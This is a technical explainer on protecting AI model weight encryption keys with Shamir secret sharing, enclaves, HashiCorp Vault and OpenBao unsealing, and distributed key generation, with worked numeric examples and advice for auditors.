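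If the dealer isn't trusted, the best way to check the shares depends on the type of key. Feldman's scheme suits an ElGamal key because it ties the shares to the public key and reveals nothing new about the private key. For a symmetric wrapping key, a hash-based scheme is usually better because it keeps the key safe from quantum computers and doesn't depend on how a generator was chosen. Publicly verifiable sharing is worth the extra exposure mainly when some holders can't check their own shares. None of these methods prevents the dealer from keeping a copy of the key. Distributed key generation does, because each holder deals one part of the key and every holder's dealing goes through the same checks.

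If the company doubts only the holders, an honest dealer can sign a list of the shares' hashes and give copies to the combiner and all the holders. At recovery, the combiner hashes each share it receives and compares the result with the list, which reveals that holder 3's 54 is false. Unlike error correction, this identifies every liar and works with any number of them, as long as three honest holders respond. Each hash should cover the entire share, because an attacker could reverse a hash of a single byte by trying 256 values. If the shares are to last for decades, the signature should also resist quantum computers.

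The signed list ends perfect secrecy, because two holders can test a guess at the key by calculating a third share and hashing it. Testing guesses this way is harmless for a random 256-bit key. The list also does not protect against a bad dealer, who can give holder 5 the share 2 and sign its hash. Every share would then match the list, and holders 3, 4 and 5 would still recover 48.

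## Reassembling the key and what that exposes

Even when every share is correct, recovering the key creates a new risk, because the whole key is then on one machine. Suppose a company wants to load a checkpoint whose data key, 35, is wrapped as the ElGamal pair (221, 80). Holders 1, 3 and 5 agree to help:

1. The holders send the combiner their shares, 64, 53 and 1. An eavesdropper who can read all three can compute the wrapping key.
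2. The combiner computes the wrapping key, 42. Its memory now contains the key and the three shares.
3. The combiner unwraps the data key, 35, and sends it to the loader. Both machines now have it.
4. The loader decrypts the file, so its memory contains the data key and readable weights.
5. The loader copies the weights to accelerators, the chips that run the model. A 2 TB model needs at least 25 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, and every one of them holds readable weights until the model shuts down.

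Encryption protects the shares in step 1, but if the combiner uses the same key pair for years, a thief can record the traffic, steal the private key later and decrypt every share. A fresh key pair for each release prevents this, provided the combiner deletes it afterwards. Because the shares stay the same until the dealer replaces them, the thief can also collect the three shares one at a time, from a different holder in each of three releases.

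Copies of the wrapping key can survive for months after step 3. An operating system that runs short of memory may write the memory holding the key to a swap file on disk. After a crash, it may save the program's memory in a crash dump, which engineers then copy and share. A snapshot of a virtual machine can also include its memory. An administrator can turn these features off on the combiner. The program can also overwrite the key after use, although languages that manage memory automatically may leave copies behind.

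### Why replacing the key doesn't undo a theft

The company can make a stolen share useless by issuing new shares of the same key, but it can't undo the theft of a wrapping key. Suppose a thief copies 20 encrypted checkpoints and their wrapped data keys in March, then finds the wrapping key, 42, in a crash dump in September. In October the company creates a new wrapping key and rewraps all 20 data keys. The thief's copies haven't changed, so the thief can still use 42 to unwrap the data keys and decrypt all 20 checkpoints.

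The company may not notice the theft, since the thief only copied a number. Until it does, the training cluster keeps wrapping new data keys under the old public key, and the thief can also decrypt the checkpoints those keys encrypt.

The white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) advises against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. A company could create a new wrapping key every few months to limit the damage if one is exposed, but the holders would then have more shares to look after.

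### Reassembly on an ordinary server

Oxide, which builds racks of servers, splits a secret among the servers in a rack. To unlock its disks, each server collects enough shares from the others, rebuilds the secret and derives the decryption keys from it. A thief who steals fewer servers than the threshold can't read their disks. But every server that unlocks this way rebuilds the whole secret, so an intruder on any one of them may be able to take it. HashiCorp Vault also reassembles its key in server memory.

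For a weight key, this arrangement gives whoever administers the combiner as much power as three colluding holders.

### Reassembly inside an enclave

An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the software inside the enclave, so holders can check which program will receive their shares before they send them.

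Turnkey, a company that manages cryptocurrency keys, uses enclaves to reassemble a master secret that it calls the Quorum Key. Turnkey's *Manifest sets and share sets* gives the example of a customer with two groups of three people. Alice, Bob and Carol review software, while Dana, Erin and Frank hold shares. Two people from each group have to act whenever the customer deploys a new version:

1. Alice and Bob review and sign a manifest, which specifies the program and its settings.
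2. The enclave starts from the manifest and generates a fresh key pair. Its attestation covers the manifest and the new public key.
3. Dana and Erin check the attestation, encrypt their shares to the new public key and send them.
4. The enclave reassembles the Quorum Key and starts the program.

The surrounding machine handles only encrypted shares. According to AWS, whose enclaves Turnkey uses, the Quorum Key is never exported to that machine. This should keep the key out of the machine's swap files and crash dumps. However, Turnkey's holders use P-256 keys, which a quantum computer could break. An attacker who had recorded enough encrypted shares could then decrypt them and compute the Quorum Key.

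The key can also move from one enclave to another. Turnkey's *QuorumOS*, the documentation for its enclave software, describes a feature called Key Forward, in which a running enclave checks a new enclave's attestation and manifest, then sends it the whole key without involving any holder. A developer that loads a model on 100 machines would probably want something similar, because asking people for shares 100 times is impractical. But a bug in the check could release the key without any holder knowing. In Turnkey's hosted service, forwarding doesn't work between deployments, so the holders must contribute again for every new version.

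The reviewers are as important as the holders. If Alice and Bob conspire, they can approve a program that exports the Quorum Key. Dana and Erin will see a valid attestation for an approved manifest and send their shares. A 3-of-5 split would not prevent this if two reviewers could still approve the software. With a single reviewer, one corrupt person would be enough. Turnkey uses a single reviewer for demonstrations and tells customers to set up proper groups before handling anything sensitive.

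Holders can also protect themselves by reviewing the program. Turnkey's *Quorum deployments* explains that the company's critical software always compiles to the same file, so a holder with the source code can check that it matches the program in the attestation. Holders should also reject old versions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which a thief starts a retired enclave that has a known flaw but whose attestation is still valid.

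### Forged attestations and physical attacks

Turnkey's *Our approach* describes the system as safe "as long as enclaves are not compromised". In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on Intel and AMD server processors that support enclaves. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module to observe or redirect encrypted data. In some of these processors, the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. The researchers used this repetition to work out secret values, including keys that sign attestations.

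Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key behind it is authorized or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker. An attacker with an extracted key could run any program on an ordinary computer and present it as the approved enclave. The holders would then encrypt their shares to the attacker's public key. Raising the threshold to 5-of-5 wouldn't help, because all five holders would be relying on the same false evidence. They could also ask for other evidence, such as proof that the request comes from a known machine in a guarded building.

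A hardware security module is a separate device designed to protect keys, usually even from someone who physically has it. Many modules can read shares from several smartcards and combine them internally. The module then keeps the wrapping key and returns only data keys.

Once the holders have unlocked the module, though, it carries out any request that its settings allow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same problem with key management services, where anyone with permission to use the key can decrypt the weights without knowing it. In their example, an attacker takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and changes the policy to gain permission to decrypt them. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when someone needs to load the weights. A module that erased the wrapping key after each release would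 have a similar effect, since using the key again would require three holders.

### Comparing three arrangements

Threshold decryption never reassembles the wrapping key, and the combiner learns only enough to unwrap one data key. In all three arrangements below, k colluding holders can still recover the wrapping key, so the table lists the other ways to steal each secret.

| | Shares combined on an ordinary host | Shares combined in an enclave or hardware module | Threshold decryption |
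|---|---|---|---|
| Who could steal the wrapping key? | an administrator of the combiner, an intruder there, or anyone who finds the key in a swap file or crash dump | someone who breaks the hardware, forges an attestation or gets malicious software approved | nobody, unless they obtain k shares |
| Who could steal a data key? | anyone who can steal the wrapping key, or an intruder on the loader | the same people, or anyone the unlocked device will answer | an intruder on the combiner or loader, or anyone who persuades k holders to respond |
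| Who could steal the weights? | anyone with the data key and the ciphertext, or an intruder on the loader | the same | the same |

The benefit of threshold decryption depends on how much the wrapping key protects. If one key wraps 20 checkpoints, an intruder who watches the combiner during one release gets one checkpoint instead of all 20. If the company has only one valuable model and is loading it at the time, the intruder gets that model either way.

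### Decrypting the weights inside the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that computing on encrypted weights isn't yet practical for large models, so some machine has to decrypt them. They describe three ways to get the weights to an accelerator:

- An enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, which has an enclave of its own.
- The accelerator alone receives the data key. The main processor passes on encrypted weights that it can't read.
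- The accelerator has no enclave, or doesn't use it. The weights travel to it unencrypted, and other protections have to keep outsiders away from the connection.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. The draft, published in March, covers the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. Each accelerator would store its keys where the host computer can't reach them, and would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything. Accelerators would also encrypt the data they send one another.

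Current chips fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on an enclave in the main processor, and commercial chip makers don't count physical attacks among the threats they defend against. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that a compromised host could leak data by running approved operations in a harmful order. They expect new hardware features to take years, so they want developers to work with chip makers early.

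The draft would also limit how fast data can leave the area where the weights are kept. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying out 2 TB would take about 23 days. But a 32-byte wrapping key would get out almost instantly, and a thief who already had the ciphertext would need only that key to decrypt the weights. The limit therefore works only if the encrypted copies stay inside too, or if the key can't be stolen.

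The draft emphasizes approval by two people for operations on the most sensitive weights or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. Developers may enforce this with "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms" or an approval workflow. Secret sharing can implement split knowledge, using a rule like the one that required a security officer. An approval workflow leaves the whole key in one place.

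### Releasing a key to a customer's machines

Some customers want to run a model on their own hardware, which makes the loader harder to trust. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026) says organizations need new ways to verify such systems before releasing models to them. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, proposed one such method, the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding which machines may receive a model's key.

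The customer's machine first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The machine then returns an attestation that covers the challenge, the running software and a fresh public key. The broker checks the attestation against a signed policy and, if everything matches, encrypts the model's key to that public key. Someone who forwards another machine's attestation can't decrypt the model's key, because they don't have the matching private key.

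OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. All 91 public tests pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. According to Pogorelec, the public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder instead of a real key.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, reports a similar test. The broker released the placeholder key to approved software and refused it to a modified version. This confirms that the policy logic works, but not that real hardware keeps the key secret. Siddique adds that if the approved software has a function for exporting weights, attestation won't stop anyone from using that function.

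The standard also requires machines to renew their permission regularly. A machine that fails to renew must stop serving the model and wipe its key. The public code can't guarantee that the key is gone from memory, and wiping it doesn't affect anything an intruder has already copied.

The model's builder and a custodian both sign the policy, but the key itself is not split, and the custodian runs the broker that releases it. Someone who controlled the broker could ignore the policy, unless the broker had protection of its own. The parties could fix this by splitting the wrapping key among the builder, the custodian and perhaps an outside organisation. Each would then check the attestation before contributing its share.

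### What developers have published

The SL5 draft lists security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, but notes that this doesn't imply they endorse it. It recommends dividing control but doesn't report that any developer already splits a weight key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a more detailed design, in which a single key service checks the loader's attestation and then sends the loader the data key. They discuss where to put this service and who could abuse it, but not how to divide its key among several parties. They read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring the service to run inside the same enclave as the model. The wrapping key then never leaves the enclave, but a large inference program runs there too, and a bug in a library such as PyTorch could expose the key.

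Restarting such an enclave is also difficult. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only in memory, and the enclave has to stay on to keep it. With secret sharing, the share holders could restore the key after a restart, as Turnkey's share holders do.

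## Using Shamir shares to unseal HashiCorp Vault

HashiCorp Vault is a server that stores keys and passwords for other programs. Its use of Shamir shares is probably the most common one in data centres. A Vault server starts out sealed, meaning it can find its encrypted data but can't decrypt it. By default, three of five holders must enter their shares to unseal it. The server then reassembles a key in memory, which carries risks. It needs no more shares until it restarts or someone seals it.

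### From the shares to the weights

HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* describes the chain of keys inside Vault. If a company also keeps the wrapping key for its models there, the chain has five links:

1. Three shares recover the unseal key.
2. The unseal key decrypts the root key.
3. The root key decrypts the keyring, which contains the encryption keys for Vault's stored data.
4. The keyring decrypts that data, including the company's wrapping key.
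5. The wrapping key unwraps a checkpoint's data key, which decrypts the weights.

Vault stores the encrypted root key and keyring in the same storage as the data. Anyone with a copy of that storage and three shares can therefore read all the data, even without the original server.

Confusingly, HashiCorp also calls each share an "unseal key", so a record of "five unseal keys" normally means five shares of one key.

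### Creating the shares

The Vault server is the dealer. With the defaults in HashiCorp's *operator init*, five shares and a threshold of three, a careful company would set it up like this:

1. Each holder creates a key pair for PGP, a long-established encryption standard, and gives the operator the public key.
2. The operator runs the command `vault operator init` with a list of the five public keys. Vault generates its keys, splits the unseal key and encrypts one share to each public key.
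3. The operator sends the encrypted shares to the holders.
4. Vault also returns a root token, a password with unlimited rights. The operator uses it to set up ordinary accounts and then revokes it.

If the operator leaves out the public keys, all five shares appear unencrypted on one screen. A dishonest operator could also list their own public keys, decrypt the shares and pass them on, so a second person should check the list before the command runs.

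A share of the 32-byte unseal key is 33 bytes long, because Vault splits the key byte by byte and adds a one-byte index to each share. The index comes last, according to Hex's *KeyX*, a library that produces compatible shares. The five sample shares in OpenBao's *Getting Started with Sealable Namespaces*, a guide to an open-source fork of Vault, have the indices 171, 180, 150, 144 and 148, so the indices needn't run from 1 to 5.

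Holders who keep shares on paper should print them in hexadecimal rather than base64, which uses capital I, lower-case l and the digit 1, characters that look alike in many typefaces.

### Unsealing a server

Holders 1, 3 and 5 can enter their shares in any order and from their own computers. The server counts the entries and recovers the unseal key after the third. Every server in a cluster needs its own three entries, so restarting a cluster of three servers takes nine entries.

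One operator with root privileges can seal a server again, which removes the root key from its memory. This is useful during a break-in because one person can seal the server, but unsealing it takes three holders.

### One account can unwrap a data key

The shares control when the server starts, but not what it does afterwards. Suppose the company keeps its wrapping key in Vault's transit engine, a component that encrypts and decrypts data without releasing the key. A theft could go like this:

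1. On Monday, three holders unseal the server and put their shares back in their safes.
2. The loader logs in and receives a token, a temporary password. Vault's policy for this account allows it to make decryption requests at the path `transit/decrypt/weights`.
3. The loader sends a wrapped data key. Vault checks the token and the policy, unwraps the key and returns it.
4. On Thursday, an intruder copies the token from the loader and sends the wrapped data key of another checkpoint. Vault makes the same checks and returns that data key too.

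No share holder takes part after Monday, so a 5-of-5 split wouldn't have prevented the theft. Until the token expires or someone revokes it, the intruder can unwrap the data key of every checkpoint they have copied, although they don't learn the wrapping key. An administrator who can edit policies could give their own account the same permission.

The security of this arrangement therefore depends on Vault's tokens and policies, and both have had flaws. HashiCorp had listed 13 Vault bulletins for 2026 by October 7, and five concern ways around Vault's access rules. A *Security Bulletin* from IBM, which owns HashiCorp, describes a case in which an account could list the names of entries under a path that a rule denied it. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-07* (2026) describes a different flaw that made Vault, under certain settings, pass its users' tokens to login plugins.

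A company could require three holders for every release by keeping the wrapping key in a separate Vault and sealing that Vault after each release, much like a hardware module that erases its key each time. But while the Vault is unsealed, the authorized account can unwrap any data key, not just the one the holders meant to release.

### Automatic unsealing

HashiCorp recommends automatic unsealing to most users, because entering shares by hand makes a server hard to automate. At startup, Vault sends its encrypted root key to a cloud key service or a hardware security module, which decrypts it without anyone having to act.

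With auto-unseal, Vault still creates shares, but they belong to a separate recovery key. Three holders of recovery shares can authorize tasks such as creating a root token. They can't unseal the server if the provider fails, because the recovery key doesn't decrypt the root key. OpenBao's *Seal/Unseal* warns that if someone permanently deletes the provider's key, nobody can recover the data, even from backups.

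| What it takes to | With Shamir shares | With automatic unsealing |
|---|---|---|
| Start a server | three holders | the provider's key service |
| Unwrap a data key | one authorized account | one authorized account |
| Create a root token by quorum | three holders | three holders of recovery shares |
| Open a stolen copy of the storage | three shares | permission to use the provider's key |
| Lose the data for good | loss of three shares | deletion of the provider's key |

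With automatic unsealing, a company trusts one provider and whoever administers its account there, instead of a quorum. OpenBao recommends strict controls on who can manage the provider's key.

HashiCorp's *Unable to Unseal Vault* lists an unreachable provider and a changed or missing key among the reasons a server may fail to unseal itself. In the paid Enterprise edition, the provider must also stay available while the server is running, because Vault uses it by default to encrypt some stored values.

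Enterprise customers can configure two or three providers, any one of which can unseal the server (a 1-of-2 or 1-of-3 arrangement). This protects against an outage but gives a thief more places to attack. Vault doesn't allow customers to combine these providers with Shamir shares.

When a company switches from Shamir shares to automatic unsealing, the existing shares become recovery shares. The holders keep the same shares and may not realize that the server no longer needs those shares to start.

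### Wrong and missing shares

Vault rejects a share that is too long, but it can't check whether a share of the right length is correct. Walling (2016), in *Vault 0.4*, reported that the server accepted two shares, then returned "Unseal failed, invalid key" after the third and reset its count to zero. The message means that the three shares together produced a key that didn't work, not necessarily that the third share was wrong.

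If exactly one of the five shares is wrong, the holders can unseal the server within three attempts. Suppose shares 1, 2 and 3 fail. The holders then try 1, 4 and 5. If those fail too, share 1 must be the wrong one, and 2, 3 and 4 will work.

A sealed server can't authenticate anyone, so anybody who can reach it over the network may be able to spoil an attempt to unseal it by entering a false share. The company should restrict access to the server while it is sealed.

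Missing or damaged shares can go unnoticed for as long as the server runs. *Vault unable to unseal, etcd backend; how to debug?*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, describes two servers with the same data, one working normally and the other rejecting the operators' shares. In that position, a company should use the working server to unwrap its data keys and rewrap them under a key held elsewhere before the server restarts, because it may otherwise lose all its data keys.

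### Replacing the shares

When a holder leaves, the company can create a new unseal key with the command `vault operator rekey`. The operator chooses the number of shares, the threshold and the new holders' public keys. Three current holders enter their shares, and Vault returns the new shares. The operator can also require the holders to enter the new shares before they take effect, which would catch a lost or miscopied share.

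Before anyone enters a share, the operator should read the settings Vault reports. In HashiCorp's *Rekeying Vault Key Shares and Key Threshold output does not match specified*, a command requested three shares with a threshold of two, but Vault reported one share and a threshold of one.

Rekeying doesn't change existing backups. A backup made in March contains the root key encrypted under the unseal key in use at the time. If a holder leaves in April, that person and two others who kept their old shares can still open the backup and take the wrapping key. If the company hasn't replaced the wrapping key, they can also unwrap data keys created after March.

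The company would need the old shares to restore the March backup, so it should keep them until it has made a new backup after rekeying and tested that the new shares open it. It should then destroy the old backups and the old shares. Replacing the wrapping key as well limits the damage if someone kept a copy.

### The 2023 timing flaw and later advisories

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-10* (2023) disclosed a timing flaw in Vault's Shamir code, CVE-2023-25000. Like Privy's library, the code used table lookups, so an attacker who could observe the processor's cache during many unseal operations might learn enough about the shares to guess the rest.

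HashiCorp wasn't sure whether the attack was practical. *CVE-2023-25000* (2023), in the OSV vulnerability database, rates its severity at 5.0 out of 10, based on an attacker with high privileges on the same machine. That attacker would have little to observe on a server that restarts a few times a year. Versions 1.13.1, 1.12.5 and 1.11.9 fixed the flaw by removing the table lookups, but programs that copied the older code may still have it.

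None of the 13 bulletins from 2026 names the Shamir code in its title, but one, HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-08* (2026), affects the people who hold shares of the key. Vault handles only one rekeying at a time, and anyone who could reach the server could start or cancel one without logging in. An attacker who had stolen some shares could have used this to stop the company from replacing them. Since version 2.0.0, released in April 2026, Vault has required a valid token as well as the shares for rekeying, although HashiCorp's *Important changes* describes a setting that restores the old behaviour.

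### How OpenBao differs

OpenBao uses the same chain of keys as Vault. Its main addition is the sealable namespace, which OpenBao (2026) introduced in version 2.6.0 in July. A namespace is a separate area of the server, usually for one customer or department. According to OpenBao's *Sealable Namespaces*, a sealable namespace has its own root key, keyring and shares, and the server's main root key can't open it while it is sealed.

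A company could therefore keep its weight keys in a sealed namespace and have three holders open it for each release, while the rest of the server keeps running. The holders unseal it once for the whole cluster, because a restarted server tries to restore access through the other servers. As in Vault, a single authorized account can unwrap data keys while the namespace is open.

An administrator with OpenBao's `sudo` permission can delete a sealed namespace and everything in it without any shares. If the namespace contained the only copy of the wrapping key, the company would lose every checkpoint that depended on that key.

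OpenBao has also changed who can carry out administrative tasks. In February 2026 it disabled unauthenticated rekeying by default, and a November fix closed a gap in how clusters enforced that setting. Under the change described in OpenBao's *Deprecating Unauthenticated Generate Root Endpoints*, a single account with `sudo` permission can create root tokens, so a threshold of three doesn't stop one administrator from gaining full access.

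### Questions for an auditor

1. Does the server use Shamir shares or automatic unsealing? If it is automatic, who can use the provider's key, change its permissions or delete it?
2. Which accounts can unwrap data keys, and who can edit the policies or create tokens? The auditor should try to unwrap a test data key with the loader's account alone. If that works, the shares don't control each use.
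3. Does anyone still have the original root token?
4. Who saw the shares when Vault created them, and who checked the list of public keys?
5. When did each holder last use their share? Restarting a spare server with a different group of three each time will test them all.
6. Which backups date from before the last rekeying, and who might still have the old shares?
7. Does the server run a version with the latest security fixes, and can anyone start a rekeying without logging in?
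8. Can the server's memory reach the disk? Since version 2.0.2, HashiCorp's official containers no longer require permission to lock memory, and HashiCorp advises customers to disable or encrypt swap.
9. Does the company log every unwrapping request, and would anyone notice if the loader's account unwrapped 20 data keys in one night?

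## Generating a shared key without a trusted dealer

Verifiable sharing can show that a dealer handed out consistent shares, but not that the dealer deleted the key. A dealer who kept a copy can unwrap every data key alone, and no holder would notice. An auditor can't rule out a copy, because it takes up 32 bytes and could be stored anywhere.

Distributed key generation (DKG) removes the need for a trusted dealer by making every holder a dealer. Each holder picks a secret number and splits it into shares, one for each holder. The wrapping key is the sum of these secret numbers, and nobody ever computes it.

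### Pedersen's protocol

Gurkan, Jovanovic and colleagues, in *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation*, credit Torben Pedersen with the first efficient DKG protocol for discrete-logarithm keys. He published it in 1991 and built it on Feldman's scheme. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, each polynomial is a straight line, and the protocol works like this:

1. Each holder draws a random secret and a random slope. Let the three lines be 10 + 3x, 20 + 5x and 12 + 7x.
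2. Each holder raises 16 to both of their numbers modulo 389 and publishes a hash of the results. Once all three hashes are out, the holders publish the results themselves: 216 and 206 for holder 1, 365 and 221 for holder 2, and 58 and 171 for holder 3.
3. Each holder privately sends every other holder the value of their line at the recipient's index.
4. Each holder runs Feldman's check on what arrives. Holder 2 gets 16 from holder 1, and both 16¹⁶ and 216 × 206² are 169.
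5. Each holder adds up the values they received and their own. The sum is their share.
6. Anyone can multiply the first published value of each holder to get the public key: 216 × 365 × 58 leaves 25.

| | Holder 1 gets | Holder 2 gets | Holder 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| From holder 2 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| From holder 3 | 19 | 26 | 33 |
| Share (sum modulo 97) | 57 | 72 | 87 |

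The shares lie on the line 42 + 15x, the sum of the three lines. The holders now have a 2-of-3 split of the private key 42, which matches the public key 25 from the ElGamal example. Nobody has computed 42, because holder 1 knows 10 but would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find 20 or 12.

A single good random number is enough to make the key unpredictable. If holder 2's device always produced 20 and holder 3's always produced 12, an outsider who knew this would still have to guess holder 1's secret. With a dealer, one faulty random number generator can expose the whole key, as it did on HTC's phone.

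### Complaints, disqualification and broadcast

Suppose holder 3 sends holder 1 the value 20 instead of 19. Holder 1 computes 16²⁰ = 365, but the published values give 58 × 171 = 193, so holder 1 complains publicly, as in Feldman's scheme. If holder 3 doesn't answer with a correct value, the others disqualify holder 3 and leave out all values from holder 3's line. The private key then becomes 10 + 20 = 30, the public key becomes 262, and the shares lie on 30 + 8x.

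Disqualification removes holder 3's contribution to the new key, but holder 3 can still add the 19 and 35 that the others sent to get 54, a valid share of that key. A company that no longer trusts holder 3 should start again without that holder.

All holders must agree on which lines to leave out. If holder 1 leaves out holder 3's line and holder 2 doesn't, their shares are 38 and 72, which combine to give 2 × 38 − 72 = 4 instead of 30 or 42. The protocol therefore needs a broadcast channel, where everyone sees the same messages. Three people in a room can create one by reading out a hash of everything they have received.

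Servers usually need a consensus protocol. *Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Chainlink, a network that supplies data to blockchains. In this design, the dealers communicate only through a channel that delivers all messages to everyone in the same order. If the dealers run this channel themselves, fewer than a third of them may be corrupt, so a group of three can't tolerate a corrupt member and a group of four can tolerate one. They can instead use an outside service, such as a blockchain.

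Complaints need a deadline, but a short one is dangerous. *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* (Bentham's Gaze) points out that network failures or a denial-of-service attack can keep a participant from complaining in time. An attacker could also cut off an honest holder who needs to answer a complaint, so that the others disqualify that holder. For a key that will last several months, the holders can wait a day.

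Publicly verifiable sharing makes complaints unnecessary, because anyone can check the encrypted shares. In the protocol of Gurkan and colleagues, participants also merge contributions as they pass them along, so the final record grows in proportion to the number of participants instead of its square. Participants who were offline can retrieve their shares later. The drawback, as with Schoenmakers's scheme, is that the resulting key can't serve as an ElGamal private key.

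### Biasing the key by dropping out

The hashes in step 2 prevent a holder from choosing a secret after seeing the others' values. Without the hashes, holder 3 could wait for the other two holders' values, then try about a million secrets until the last 20 bits of the public key were all 0.

Even with the hashes, holder 3 can decide late whether to stay in. Suppose holder 3 wants an even public key and deliberately sends holder 1 a false value. When holder 1 complains, every holder has already published their values, so holder 3 can calculate that the public key will be 25 if they answer the complaint and 262 if they don't. Since 25 is odd, holder 3 stays silent, and the others disqualify them.

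Half the time the key is already even and holder 3 answers. Otherwise, holder 3 drops out, which gives an even key half the time, so the last bit is 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. With two corrupt holders among five, the attackers can choose among four keys and get an even one about 15 times out of 16.

Rosario Gennaro, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin published this kind of attack in 1999, eight years after Pedersen's protocol. Their repair, which also appears in the journal version by Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, settles who takes part before anyone can see the public key:

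1. The holders share their secrets with Pedersen's verifiable scheme, which hides the coefficients. If holder 3's second line is 4 + 9x, holder 3 publishes 16¹² × 13⁴ = 176 for the secret 12.
2. The holders deal with complaints and fix the list of contributors.
3. Only then do they publish the values for Feldman's check, such as 58 for holder 3, and multiply them to get the public key.
4. If holder 3 now refuses or publishes a false value, the others don't drop the contribution. Holders 1 and 2 pool the 19 and 26 they received from holder 3, compute 2 × 19 − 26 = 12, and work out the 58 themselves.

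The private key is 42 whatever holder 3 does after step 2. But there must be enough honest holders to recover a missing secret. In a 4-of-5 arrangement with two corrupt holders, the three honest holders couldn't recover it.

The repair roughly doubles the data the holders send. Five holders send one another 40 private numbers instead of 20, and each publishes two sets of values. In *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation*, Katz counts six rounds of messages for the repaired protocol, while Gurkan and colleagues count three for the usual version of Pedersen's.

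Katz also proves that no one-round protocol can prevent bias, even if only one holder is corrupt and regardless of prior setup. A holder who sends last can see everyone else's messages before choosing which message to send, or whether to send one at all. Two rounds are enough if most holders are honest. Without an honest majority, no protocol can both prevent bias and guarantee that it finishes.

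### When the bias does no harm

A biased ElGamal key is as safe as an unbiased one. In effect, the attackers add a known number to the private key, and anyone who knows that number can convert ciphertexts from one key to the other. The ciphertext (221, 80) from the earlier example encrypts 35 under the public key 25, whose private key is 42. Multiplying the second number by the first gives (221, 175), which encrypts 35 for the private key 43. The owner of that key computes 221⁴³ = 5 and divides 175 by 5 to get 35.

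Attackers who could read messages encrypted under a key they had shifted could also read messages encrypted under an ordinary key, by first converting them to the shifted key. Gurkan and colleagues call schemes with this property rekeyable and prove that Pedersen's protocol is safe for them, even against attackers who send their protocol messages last. They assume that the attackers choose which holders to control before the protocol starts. BLS signatures are also rekeyable.

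Bias in the key can cause more trouble for other signatures. Gennaro and colleagues proved that Pedersen's protocol is sufficient for threshold Schnorr signatures, but later researchers found an attack on that combination that works when the attacker opens many signing sessions at once. Breidenbach and colleagues still consider the bias harmless for Schnorr signatures but warn that it makes threshold ECDSA signatures insecure. They chose an unbiased protocol because nobody can predict how a key will be used later, and they give the example of a lottery won by the holder with the smallest share.

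The bias isn't a reason to reject Pedersen's protocol for a wrapping key that only decrypts data keys. A company that has a well-reviewed implementation of an unbiased protocol should probably use it anyway, because the few extra rounds add almost no work for five holders.

### Cancelling the other holders' keys

Some simplified protocols leave out the hashes in step 2, which can let the last contributor take over the key. Suppose the company wants a 3-of-3 key. Holder 3 waits until the others have published 216 and 365, whose product is 262. Holder 3 then picks the private key 7, whose public key is 171, and contributes 171 ÷ 262 = 210. Multiplying all three contributions gives 171, so the other two secrets have cancelled out and holder 3 can decrypt everything alone.

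In a 2-of-3 arrangement, the checks on the private values would stop this. In a group of realistic size, holder 3 doesn't know which power of 16 gives 210. Two correct values on a line would reveal it, so holder 3 can't send correct values to both of the others. With a 3-of-3 key, the polynomial is a parabola, which two values don't determine, so holder 3 can make up a value for each of the others and then calculate published values that fit. This attack is possible whenever fewer than k honest holders check the shares.

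A proof of possession prevents the attack by making each contributor show that they know the secret behind their published value. For the honest contribution 58, holder 3 could do it like this:

1. Holder 3 draws a random number, say 5, and computes 16⁵ = 221.
2. Holder 3 hashes 221 and 58 together with their own name and an identifier for the run. Let the result be 4.
3. Holder 3 publishes 221 and 5 + 4 × 12 = 53.
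4. The others check that 16⁵³ equals 221 × 58⁴. Both are 42.

The random number 5 hides the secret 12. Holder 3 would have to know the exponent of 210 to produce such a proof for it. Hashing the name and the run identifier stops a holder from copying someone else's contribution along with its proof.

### Protocols with and without deadlines

The protocols described so far are synchronous, meaning they rely on every message arriving before a known deadline. Asynchronous protocols assume only that messages arrive eventually. The survey *SoK* (2025) classifies DKG protocols for discrete-logarithm keys by this difference and by the cryptographic tools they use.

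An asynchronous protocol sets no deadlines for messages, so nobody can tell a holder who will never reply from a slow one. If t of the n holders may be corrupt, the others can wait for only n − t messages. The t missing holders may all be honest, so t of the messages received may be false. Honest messages must outnumber false ones, so n − t must be more than 2t, which means n must be more than 3t. With five holders, an asynchronous protocol tolerates one corrupt holder, while a synchronous one tolerates two.

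The holders must also agree on whose secrets to add up, because they may have received different ones. *Ocior* (2025) presents a four-phase protocol for this. Each holder first adds the hash of a random number to its secret and shares the result. The holders then agree on a set of participants whose sharing succeeded, reconstruct the random numbers for that set, and remove the hashes to derive their keys. The hashes keep the contributions hidden until the set is fixed.

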